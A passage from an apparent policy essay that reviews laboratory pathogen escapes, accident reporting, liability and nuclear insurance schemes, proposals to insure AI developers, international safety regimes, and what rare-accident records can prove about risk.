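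Merial sent partly treated waste through a pipe to the institute's treatment plant. The pipe leaked, and floodwater and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud towards the farms. The pipe had been in poor condition for a long time and people on the site knew it, but organisations that share a drain can each leave the repair to the other.

The virus infected 278 animals, and officials had 1,578 killed to stop it spreading. The estimated cost was £200 million. Because officials had missed an infected farm, they relaxed controls too early, and the disease came back in September. Britain later moved the inspection of animal-disease laboratories from the farming ministry, a major customer of the institute, to the Health and Safety Executive. This removed a conflict of interest, and Japan made a similar change to its nuclear regulator after Fukushima.

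### Samples that were supposed to be dead

Scientists often kill a pathogen so they can study it in a room with less protection. If the treatment fails, the people in that room have no reason to take precautions, so a single mistake removes several barriers.

The 2004 SARS leak at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing probably began when a doctoral student tried to inactivate a sample of the virus with a solution that nobody had properly checked. The sample apparently remained infectious and contaminated a room that housed an electron microscope. That student and another went to hospital in February. A third student, who did not work with the virus, fell ill in March, and nobody knows exactly how she caught it.

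The outbreak became public only in April, when a nurse who had treated the third student developed SARS. The student's mother, who had also cared for her, died. The nurse infected five more people, and another researcher at the institute caught the virus separately, bringing the total to 11 cases. Officials quarantined 747 people and stopped the outbreak. A joint report by the WHO and China in April left out the two February cases, according to Dhawan and colleagues. The WHO criticised the institute's handling of live virus and its monitoring of staff. In November, China issued national regulations on laboratory biosafety.

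The CDC made a similar mistake in June 2014. Scientists at one of its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta sent anthrax samples they believed were dead to colleagues in less protected rooms. They discovered the error when bacteria grew on a plate they had kept from the same batch. Dozens of staff might have breathed in spores, but Blacksell and colleagues record no infections. The CDC stopped its high-containment laboratories from sending out biological material while it reviewed their procedures.

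Less than a year later, investigators found that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories, again because its staff had not fully killed the bacteria. The CDC had published a report in July 2014 on its own accident, so the army could have read about the danger. As with the Babcock & Wilcox memos before Three Mile Island, a written warning was not enough to make another group check its own work.

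In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus, even though it had passed the required safety tests. A test on a small sample can easily miss a little live virus in a large batch. The virus severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10. Swedish researchers had already warned that the method for killing the virus did not always work.

### Expired disinfectant in Lanzhou

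Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas. Live *Brucella* bacteria escaped in the exhaust and drifted over a veterinary research institute and nearby homes. The bacteria cause brucellosis, which is rarely fatal but can bring months of fever, joint pain and fatigue, and sometimes returns years later.

The leak went unnoticed for about three months. According to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*, two students at the institute tested positive on 28 November, and by late December 181 of the 671 people the institute tested had tested positive. Wang (2019) reported just over 200 infections at the end of December in *Hundreds infected by bacteria in emissions*. As the authorities tested more widely, the number rose to 10,528 by November 2020, about 15% of everyone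 tested.

These tests detect antibodies, so a positive result does not prove that someone fell ill or caught the bacteria from the factory. Published accounts also differ on how many people had symptoms. But earlier surveys had found little brucellosis in Lanzhou, so the leak probably caused most of these infections.

The authorities revoked the factory's licence to make the vaccine, punished officials and later had the factory dismantled. More than 3,200 people signed compensation agreements. In December 2020, 61 of the 140 employees of another *Brucella* vaccine maker, in Chongqing, tested positive. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* explains that workers had handled the live vaccine in the open without protective covers. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* describes an earlier accident at a Spanish vaccine plant, reported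 in 1987, in which a ventilation failure caused acute infections in 28 workers.

Of the 16 escapes that Blacksell's team found, 11 came from research or university laboratories, which are also the usual focus of debates about leaks. But the leaks at Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou came from production plants, and the one at Pirbright probably did too. A factory grows far more of a pathogen than most experiments need, so a broken filter or drain can release enough to infect people or animals well beyond the site. The funding bans and university committees that govern American research would do little to control a commercial vaccine plant.

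### Smallpox in Birmingham and the influenza of 1977

In some cases investigators are fairly sure that a laboratory was involved but do not know how the pathogen got out. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and became the last person known to have died of it. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct. But when the Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, experts disputed that route, and the court acquitted the university.

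Countries then destroyed their remaining smallpox stocks or moved them to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Reducing the number of places that hold a virus prevents accidents more reliably than improving every laboratory, but only if people know where all the samples are. In 2014, staff clearing out a laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox in cold storage.

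The influenza of 1977 did far more harm, and its origin is less certain. H1N1, a type of flu that had disappeared in 1957, reappeared in China and the Soviet Union twenty years later and spread around the world. It mostly infected people under 21, since older people had been exposed to it before. Flu viruses normally change from year to year, but this one closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, which suggests it may have been kept frozen in the meantime.

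Dhawan and colleagues treat the outbreak as a laboratory release. Some samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a feature of weakened strains that scientists were developing for vaccines. But nobody has identified the laboratory, and Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident. The virus may instead have come from a trial in which doctors gave people a vaccine that had not been weakened enough. That would still be a human error, but not a failure of containment, so better filters or airlocks would not have prevented it.

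Genetic evidence of this kind can be misleading. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes spread among horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used in its diagnostic tests, which led many investigators to suspect a leak. Between 2000 and 2003, almost the same virus turned up far from any laboratory that worked with it. It had barely changed in five years, which suggests that the virus can sometimes stay the same in nature, and the original investigators reconsidered their conclusion.

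### The origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 is not a documented leak, because nobody has established how the virus first infected people. Doctors identified the first known cluster of cases in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The virus may have spread from an animal, perhaps one on sale at the city's Huanan market, or it may have escaped during research.

Investigators found traces of SARS-CoV-2 at the Huanan market in Wuhan, including on stalls that sold wildlife. But infected people could have left those traces, and several early patients had no known link to the market. Nobody has found the animal that would have passed the virus to humans. An institute in Wuhan studied related coronaviruses, but nobody has shown that it had this virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

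A WHO mission in 2021 considered it highly unlikely that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident. In June 2025, the WHO's permanent advisory group on new pathogens reported that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided all the information the group had requested.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In 2023, four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, said that a research-related origin was more likely, also with low confidence. Analysts use "low confidence" when their information is thin or hard to corroborate.

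Dhawan and colleagues compared the pandemic with seven outbreaks that they attribute to laboratories or vaccine makers, and found several common features, such as earlier safety concerns and an unusual place of origin. They stress that this does not establish where the virus came from. The comparison is weak evidence because they did not check how often natural outbreaks have the same features, and governments are often slow to tell the public about natural outbreaks too.

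### What laboratories would have to report

To calculate how often pathogens escape, researchers need to know the number of escapes and the amount of laboratory work done. Three infections a year, for example, would be much more alarming among 300 workers than among 30,000. Most databases include only some of the escapes and don't record how much work laboratories did.

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents under 1,052 licences, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences. These led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. But a licence can cover a small company or a large university department, and the surveillance system does not record how many people work under it. From 2016 to 2023, private companies reported an average of 11.5 incidents per 1,000 licences a year, while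 government public-health laboratories reported 165. The figures do not show whether the companies are safer, do less dangerous work or report fewer of their incidents.

A better rule would require every laboratory to file a yearly report, even if it had no accidents. The report would give the number of workers and the hours they spent on each pathogen, and factories would also give the volume of each pathogen they grew. Without these reports, a laboratory that had no accidents looks the same as one that did not report its accidents.

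For each accident, the laboratory would have to report what failed, how the failure was discovered, whether the pathogen left the building, and whether it infected anyone. Exposures, infections and escapes should be counted separately, since most exposures harm nobody. The reporting form should also stay the same from year to year. Balbontin and colleagues found that "human factors" rose from about 10% to about 25% of reported causes in Canada, possibly because a new form in 2018 gave examples of what the term meant.

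Laboratories would also need to keep genetic records of the strains they hold. Investigators traced the Pirbright virus within days because they knew which strains the site used. If the pathogen had been a common one and there had been no such records, they might never have connected the farm to the laboratory.

Finally, somebody has to check how many accidents the reports miss. Suppose laboratories report 40 accidents in a year, an anonymous survey of their staff uncovers 30, and 15 appear in both. The official reports then contain half of the accidents that the survey found. If they also contain half of all accidents, the true total is about 80:

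40 × 30 / 15 = 80

This assumes that accidents in one list are no more likely than the rest to be in the other. In practice, people are more likely to mention a serious accident than a minor one, both to their employer and in a survey, so the true total would probably be higher than 80.

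## What makes operators and governments comply

A rule requiring laboratories to report accidents achieves nothing if they ignore it. Nuclear and biosafety regimes do use some deterrence to enforce their safety rules. But regulators mostly threaten people for breaking a rule or hiding a fact, which is usually deliberate, and far less often for the accident itself.

### Fines, prosecutions and lost licences

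The NRC can fine a company up to $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). Davis-Besse's long closure cost FirstEnergy nearly $900,000 a day, more than twice the maximum daily fine for a single violation, so the power to keep a plant closed is a stronger threat than the power to fine its owner.

In 2006, FirstEnergy also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC about the state of the reactor lid. Juries later convicted two of its former employees of concealing facts from the agency. No one was tried for the corrosion itself, which did not result from a deliberate decision.

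Laboratories face similar threats. Possessing a select agent without registering it is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In 2007 the CDC suspended all of Texas A&M University's work with select agents because the university had not reported a worker's brucellosis infection. The university later paid $1 million. Under the July 2026 policy on dangerous research, a scientist can also lose federal funding for up to five years, which would end many academic careers.

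The armed forces have no licence to lose, so the threat is mostly to careers. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing the warheads were on board, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The Air Force removed several commanders. In 2008, after learning that the Air Force had also mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan, the Secretary of Defense forced out its civilian head and its top general.

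The threat of punishment can discourage people from reporting problems. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Prosecutors charged him with dozens of offences. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials, but convicted him of fraud over research contracts and of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit, and he went to prison. The case gives other scientists a reason not to report missing vials, whatever the merits of the charges.

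### Why lawsuits are too weak a threat

Courts can also make whoever causes an accident pay the victims. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell asked when this threat is enough and when the government should set safety rules in advance. He compared the two approaches on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

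Liability has the advantage on knowledge, because a company usually understands its own operations better than a regulator does. It is much weaker when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is:

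1% × $1 billion = $10 million

It therefore has a reason to spend as if the danger were a hundredth of its true size. If there is only an even chance that the victims will sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source, the figure falls to $5 million. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into a formula. The company's expected loss is

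p × q × min(h, y)

where p is the chance of an accident, q the chance of a lawsuit, h the harm and y the company's assets. The last term means whichever of the harm and the assets is smaller.

Suppose that a $50 million safety system would halve the chance of the accident. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $5 million, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it. If a regulator makes the system a condition of operating, the company needs it to operate, regardless of how much it could pay after an accident.

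The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. Suppose a cheaper system costs $8 million and also halves the risk. Under strict liability, the system cuts the company's expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, which does not justify the price. Under a negligence rule, if courts accept the system as proper care, buying it removes the whole $10 million expected loss, so the company buys it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves the general point. Neither rule, however, would lead this company to spend $50 million.

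A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one safety standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell's 1983 model therefore favours combining safety rules with liability in most cases. The rule sets a minimum, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to do more. But when a company's assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the rule alone. A laboratory that could start a pandemic is close to that extreme, because the harm could run to trillions of dollars and the victims might never learn where the virus came from.

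Another remedy is to make companies hold enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm they might do (analysed in Shavell 2005). American law requires this of drivers and some firms that handle hazardous waste, and nuclear power has the most elaborate version of the requirement.

### The nuclear insurance pool

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance and limits how much they have to pay. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

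| Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| The same owners, up to 5% more if a court finds that the money may run out | About $750 million |
| Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

The limit is therefore a little over $16 billion. The owners pay their $158 million per reactor only after an accident exhausts the first $500 million. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The insurance also covers the operator's suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether to sue the operator or the company that made a faulty valve. After a sufficiently serious accident, the operator cannot defend itself by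 arguing that it was careful.

The system worked well after Three Mile Island. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, and some sent back what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, roughly half of what the first layer then covered. No American accident has cost more than that layer covers, so the shared pool is untested.

An accident on the scale of Fukushima would exhaust the compensation available under the US Price-Anderson Act. The Japanese government puts the total cost of Fukushima at more than 23 trillion yen, or roughly $150 billion, although this includes dismantling the plant, which Price-Anderson does not cover. European limits can be far lower. The paper *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the tiers of the system built on the Paris Convention, which many western European countries have joined: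 at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the government of the country concerned and €300 million from the member governments together.

### Whether the cap makes operators careless

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. The cap also weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose a company with one reactor and $10 billion in assets causes $100 billion of harm. Without the cap, the victims could take everything the company owns, but with it the company's share of the pool is at most about $166 million, the same as the blameless owner of any other reactor pays.

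A liability cap well above what a company is worth, combined with compulsory insurance, provides more money for victims than unlimited liability would, because bankruptcy limits what the company can pay anyway. This is the usual defence of caps, but it doesn't show that the company will be careful. According to Shavell's 1986 paper, insurance gives a company reason to take proper care if insurers can see how careful it is and charge accordingly, but makes it less careful if they can't. He gives the example of a utility whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its reactor operators. Poor operator training was one of the main failings at Three Mile Island.

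Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, but premiums are too low to influence operators much. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Even if a careful operator paid half as much as a careless one, it would save less in a year than the Davis-Besse plant lost in a day while it was shut down.

The operator's strongest financial reason to be careful is the risk of losing the plant. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. The liability cap does not reduce that loss. It probably affects whether companies build reactors more than how carefully they run them, as Congress intended.

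Japan's experience also suggests that removing the cap would achieve little. Japanese law set no limit on TEPCO's liability, yet the company put off its tsunami defences. It had to carry only 120 billion yen of cover, about $1.5 billion at the time, and in 2012 the government took control of the company to keep it solvent. Japan is only one case, but unlimited liability failed there in the way Shavell's argument predicts.

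The shared pool may improve safety more than the cap harms it. Every owner pays for a disaster at any plant, so each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. This helps explain why American operators accept inspections by their competitors.

### Insuring AI developers the same way

Some researchers want a similar system for artificial intelligence. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, and it would have to carry insurance.

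Shavell argues that developers have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe because they could not pay for the damage. Trout adds that the developers who get furthest ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the risk. A distant lawsuit will not worry them, but they have to pay an insurance premium now. Unlike a penalty, a premium affects even managers who think a disaster is impossible, because its size depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

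Trout also expects insurers to act rather like regulators. Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to rely on their usual statistics, so they would have to study how one might happen, inspect developers and pay for safety research. In most industries, insurers hold back from such work because competitors can copy their research and customers can leave. Trout's scheme would require insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and would require developers to buy cover. Trout intends the scheme to supplement regulation, not replace it.

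The obvious objection to insuring AI is that nobody knows what to charge. In a blog post, the writer Aashish Reddy argues that nuclear insurers could estimate risks because reactor designs were fairly stable and earlier incidents provided data, whereas AI systems change quickly and there is no record of AI catastrophes. For a $100 billion policy, an insurer needs $100 million a year to cover the expected loss if it puts the annual chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion if it puts the chance at 1 in 100. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls first for a national database of AI incidents, because insurers can't set prices without data on losses. It also recommends that Congress prepare a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson but introduce it in stages.

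Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and could do the same for AI disasters. This would help insurers estimate the cost of a given disaster, but it would help less with estimating its probability. The two premiums above differ tenfold only because they assume different probabilities.

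It may also be hard to prove who caused a harm involving AI. Investigators can usually trace radioactive material to the reactor that released it, but a court might struggle to blame an AI developer for an outbreak if the system's answers contributed through several people and several steps. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes even over what counts as an AI incident.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, October 2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests two ways to raise more money. Developers could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. Dattani (2026), in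 *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also favours a mutual, which would enforce safety standards and have developers review one another's incidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that developers could lend the mutual their engineers, who understand the systems better than any insurance company.

An AI mutual would have fewer members than the nuclear pool, which spreads a loss over 95 reactors. If five developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion. They would have a strong reason to monitor each other, but they could also agree on standards that suit them all. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had little effect until the NRC closed the plant, so an AI mutual would probably also need the backing of a strong regulator.

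Insurance doesn't fully solve Shavell's problem either, because insurers can also go bankrupt. A pool with $16 billion that faces a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss can lose only the $16 billion, so it will set premiums based on an expected loss of $160 million, not $1 billion. If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim. For losses too large to insure, Trout relies on a separate scheme in which the government is the insurer of last resort.

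These objections are weaker for moderately large accidents, which some developers could afford to pay for. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so it could pay a $100 billion judgment and would have good reason to avoid one. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which is likely to cause disputes over who pays (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). For the worst accidents, though, Shavell's argument implies that liability alone will not make developers careful enough.

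### Reactors in other countries

A government can't fine a foreign power company or revoke its licence. The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly.

Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, promise to license and inspect their civil nuclear power plants and to keep the regulator separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power. Every three years, each country writes a report on how it is keeping these promises. Other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no international inspections or penalties, so a country that does badly faces only criticism from its peers.

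The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives governments a regular reason to examine their own plants, but they can ignore the result. Japan belonged to the convention from the start and still kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident. Switzerland then proposed an amendment to strengthen the convention's rules on preventing large releases of radioactive material, including at older plants. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members instead adopted a declaration that is not legally binding.

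Power companies founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It extended the American system of peer review to the rest of the world. Teams from other companies visit each plant about every four years and give their findings to the operator in confidence. Unlike diplomats in Vienna, these teams can see the plant's physical condition. But the association cannot close a plant, and many of its members lack a regulator as strong as the NRC to back up its advice.

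Money and the promise of membership in the European Union sometimes worked better than advice. When the Soviet Union collapsed, western governments worried about its ageing reactors and began paying for fire protection, backup equipment and training. Some critics feared these improvements would keep dangerous plants open longer. The European Union made closing the most worrying reactors a condition of joining. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria together shut eight and received money towards the cost. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 under a similar bargain with western governments. These conditions were partly a threat, because a country that refused would have lost something it wanted, but they applied to a deliberate choice about whether to keep a reactor running.

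### Helping a rival make its weapons safer

If a Russian or Pakistani warhead exploded by accident, other countries might suffer from the fallout or mistake the explosion for an attack. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to help its rivals avoid such accidents. Weaver reports that two studies in the mid-1990s, one by Sandia and one from a NATO workshop, concluded that the five officially recognised nuclear powers should exchange advice on weapon safety and security.

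Helping a rival make its weapons safer would carry risks for both sides. An engineer explaining a safety device might reveal something else about the weapon. The help could also make the rival's weapons more reliable, or encourage it to keep more of them ready for use. A government that stores its warheads away from its missiles for fear of an accident might put them together once it trusts the warheads. The studies recommended informal exchanges between specialists because a formal summit would be counterproductive. Weaver wanted more such exchanges, particularly with India and Pakistan.

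Hatz describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on when this kind of sharing succeeds. Ding examined cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that success depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Sharing a complex device requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information.

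Rivals can share safety ideas without trusting each other, as they could with the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials described the idea in public in 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy it. Soviet engineers could develop their own version without seeing an American one, so the Americans did not have to reveal how theirs worked.

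In the 1990s the United States also gave Russia protective blankets and safer railway wagons for transporting warheads. This equipment goes around the warhead, so neither side had to reveal what was inside. Strong links and weak links would be much harder to share because they have to fit the rest of the weapon's design. American and Chinese weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in the same decade, but the visits ended after American politicians accused China of stealing warhead secrets. By Ding's reasoning, rivals could exchange simple AI safety practices fairly easily, but not methods that require access to the inner workings of each other's systems.

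### Few inspectors for laboratories abroad

Countries have much less influence over each other's laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but does not set safety standards for ordinary research. It also has no inspectors, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft agreement.

The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak or leak may threaten other countries. The organisation can't enter a laboratory uninvited or penalise a government that fails to notify it. It was still waiting for information from China about the origin of COVID-19 more than five years after the pandemic began.

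International nuclear safety inspections are not compulsory. The IAEA inspectors who have a right to visit civil nuclear sites check whether anyone has diverted material that could be used in a bomb. Still, nearly every country with power reactors has to explain its safety record to the others, and its operators let foreign colleagues walk around their plants. No comparable system covers laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens.

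Smallpox is the exception, because World Health Organization teams inspect the only two laboratories that still officially hold the virus, one American and one Russian, about every two years. Both governments agreed to the inspections. Inspecting every laboratory in the world that handles dangerous pathogens would take far more people, but governments could start with the few dozen at biosafety level 4.

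## What the accident record can and cannot prove

An inspector can check that an operator follows the rules, but not that the rules make a catastrophe as unlikely as the operator claims. Counting past catastrophes is a weak test of that claim when catastrophes are very rare, because a safe system and a rather dangerous one can both run for decades without one.

### No explosion in about thirty accidents

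The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has had n chances to happen and never has, we can be 95% confident that its probability on each chance is below about 3/n. For 32 accidents, that upper limit is about one in ten.

The reasoning works backwards from the clean record. If each accident had a one in ten chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through 30 of them without one would be:

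0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

That is low enough to rule out any higher chance of an explosion per accident. But if the chance were one in 100, the record would still be clean 74% of the time. The record therefore cannot show whether a weapon meets Walske's limit of one in a million or is 10,000 times worse. Confirming one in a million would take about three million accidents without an explosion, or about three million years at the Cold War rate of roughly one accident a year.

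Even a limit of one in ten is too favourable. Weaver counts more than 35 events by the end of 1960, using a list that includes lesser incidents, but many of the weapons involved had removable cores and could not have caused a nuclear explosion. If only half of the Pentagon's 32 accidents put a complete weapon at risk, the limit rises to about one in five.

Counting more events doesn't help enough. Even if each of the 1,200 weapons that Sandia later traced to incidents and accidents before 1968 had been a fair test, the limit would be 1 in 400, still 2,500 times Walske's. They were not fair tests, because many of the incidents were mild and the outcomes for weapons in the same crash were not independent.

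Engineers therefore have to show why a weapon would not explode. Weaver describes how the laboratories model accidents on computers and correct the models by testing real parts and whole weapons. They keep testing as the weapons age. The most useful evidence concerns simple physical facts. A laboratory cannot stage a million plane crashes, but it can heat hundreds of weak links and check that each one fails at the right temperature. That result matters in any fire, whatever started it.

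Testing has its own limit, because the tests may all miss the same fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor's protection system has no faults. Suppose the assessor also sees a 5% chance that the system has a rare fault and that the tests are so alike that if one misses it, they all will. By the paper's formula, no number of successful tests could then guarantee a confidence above about 93%:

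0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 93%

More of the same tests would not help this assessor, who needs a different kind of test or a separate analysis of the design.

### Counting melted cores

Reactors have had severe accidents, so their record is more informative. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an overview from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts the world's experience at more than 20,000 reactor-years. At the NRC's figure of one severe core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there should have been about two. There have been three if we count sites (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five if we count cores, because three melted at Fukushima.

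Researchers disagree about which other accidents to include. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, add a 1967 accident at a British power reactor. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, omits it but includes three partial meltdowns in France and East Germany. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events that damaged a core. Only Raju gives the rate both ways, but adding two accidents to the other totals gives the missing figures.

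| Count | Accidents, with Fukushima as one | Reactor-years | Rate with Fukushima as one | Rate with Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three best-known accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,600 |

Every rate in the table is worse than 1 in 10,000, but bad luck could explain some of the difference. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 32%, which is unremarkable, and the chance of five or more would be about 5%, which is suspicious. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, so it includes the NRC's figure. With Visualizing Energy's ten accidents, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, since the chance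 of that many at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 is only about 1 in 30,000. The conclusion depends heavily on whether a small partial meltdown in the 1960s counts as core damage.

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each reactor also adds its own years of operation to the total. Rose and Sweeting count it as one because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju's count is the right one for estimating how many cores the world loses on average. But the 5% figure above assumes that accidents happen independently, and the three meltdowns did not, so the 5% overstates the evidence against the NRC's figure.

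The triple meltdown also casts doubt on how analysts assess risk. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, point out that analysts usually assess one reactor at a time, as if it had no neighbours. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) adds that they assume that whatever starts an accident is unrelated to the state of the plant's protections. The tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent one in ten chance of failing in a given year, exactly 12 would fail together about once in 85 billion years.

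The NRC's figure also applies only to American plants, which had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011 with one core melt at a commercial plant, Three Mile Island. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt by then was about 31%, so the American record is consistent with the figure but doesn't confirm it. Even a record with no core melts would have been too short to confirm it. The rule of three also applies to years of operation, and *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, calculates that showing a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year takes about 30,000 years of combined experience without a catastrophe.

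### Whether newer reactors are safer

Dividing the number of past accidents by the years of reactor operation treats a reactor from the 1950s and one from last year as equally dangerous. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) criticises a French newspaper article that used this method to declare an accident in Europe within 30 years certain. The article multiplied the past accident rate by the number of reactors and years and got 1.2. That is the expected number of accidents, and even on the article's assumptions it implies about a 70% chance of at least one.

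Most core melts happened early in the history of nuclear power, so Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted a falling trend to the accident rate. The trend gave about 3 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years for 2011, close to the American industry's own estimate of 2. This supports the view that reactors have become safer, but a single accident can change the estimate greatly. Adding Fukushima to the data more than tripled it, and in the model the researchers preferred, Fukushima increased the estimated risk tenfold.

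Manufacturers claim much lower rates for new designs. Areva, for example, estimated about 7 in 10 million for its EPR. Raju considers such figures impossible to reconcile with the record. Even in a model where reactors could become up to fifty times safer over the years, he estimated a chance of about 1 in 100 billion that Areva's figure was right.

That result depends on the limit of fifty. Areva's figure would require a more than 500-fold improvement on the past average, which Raju's model excludes from the start. The World Nuclear Association cites a 2010 report in which the calculated frequency of large releases fell 1,600-fold from the earliest designs to the newest. But that number comes from the same kind of calculation that Raju distrusts, so it can't settle the dispute either.

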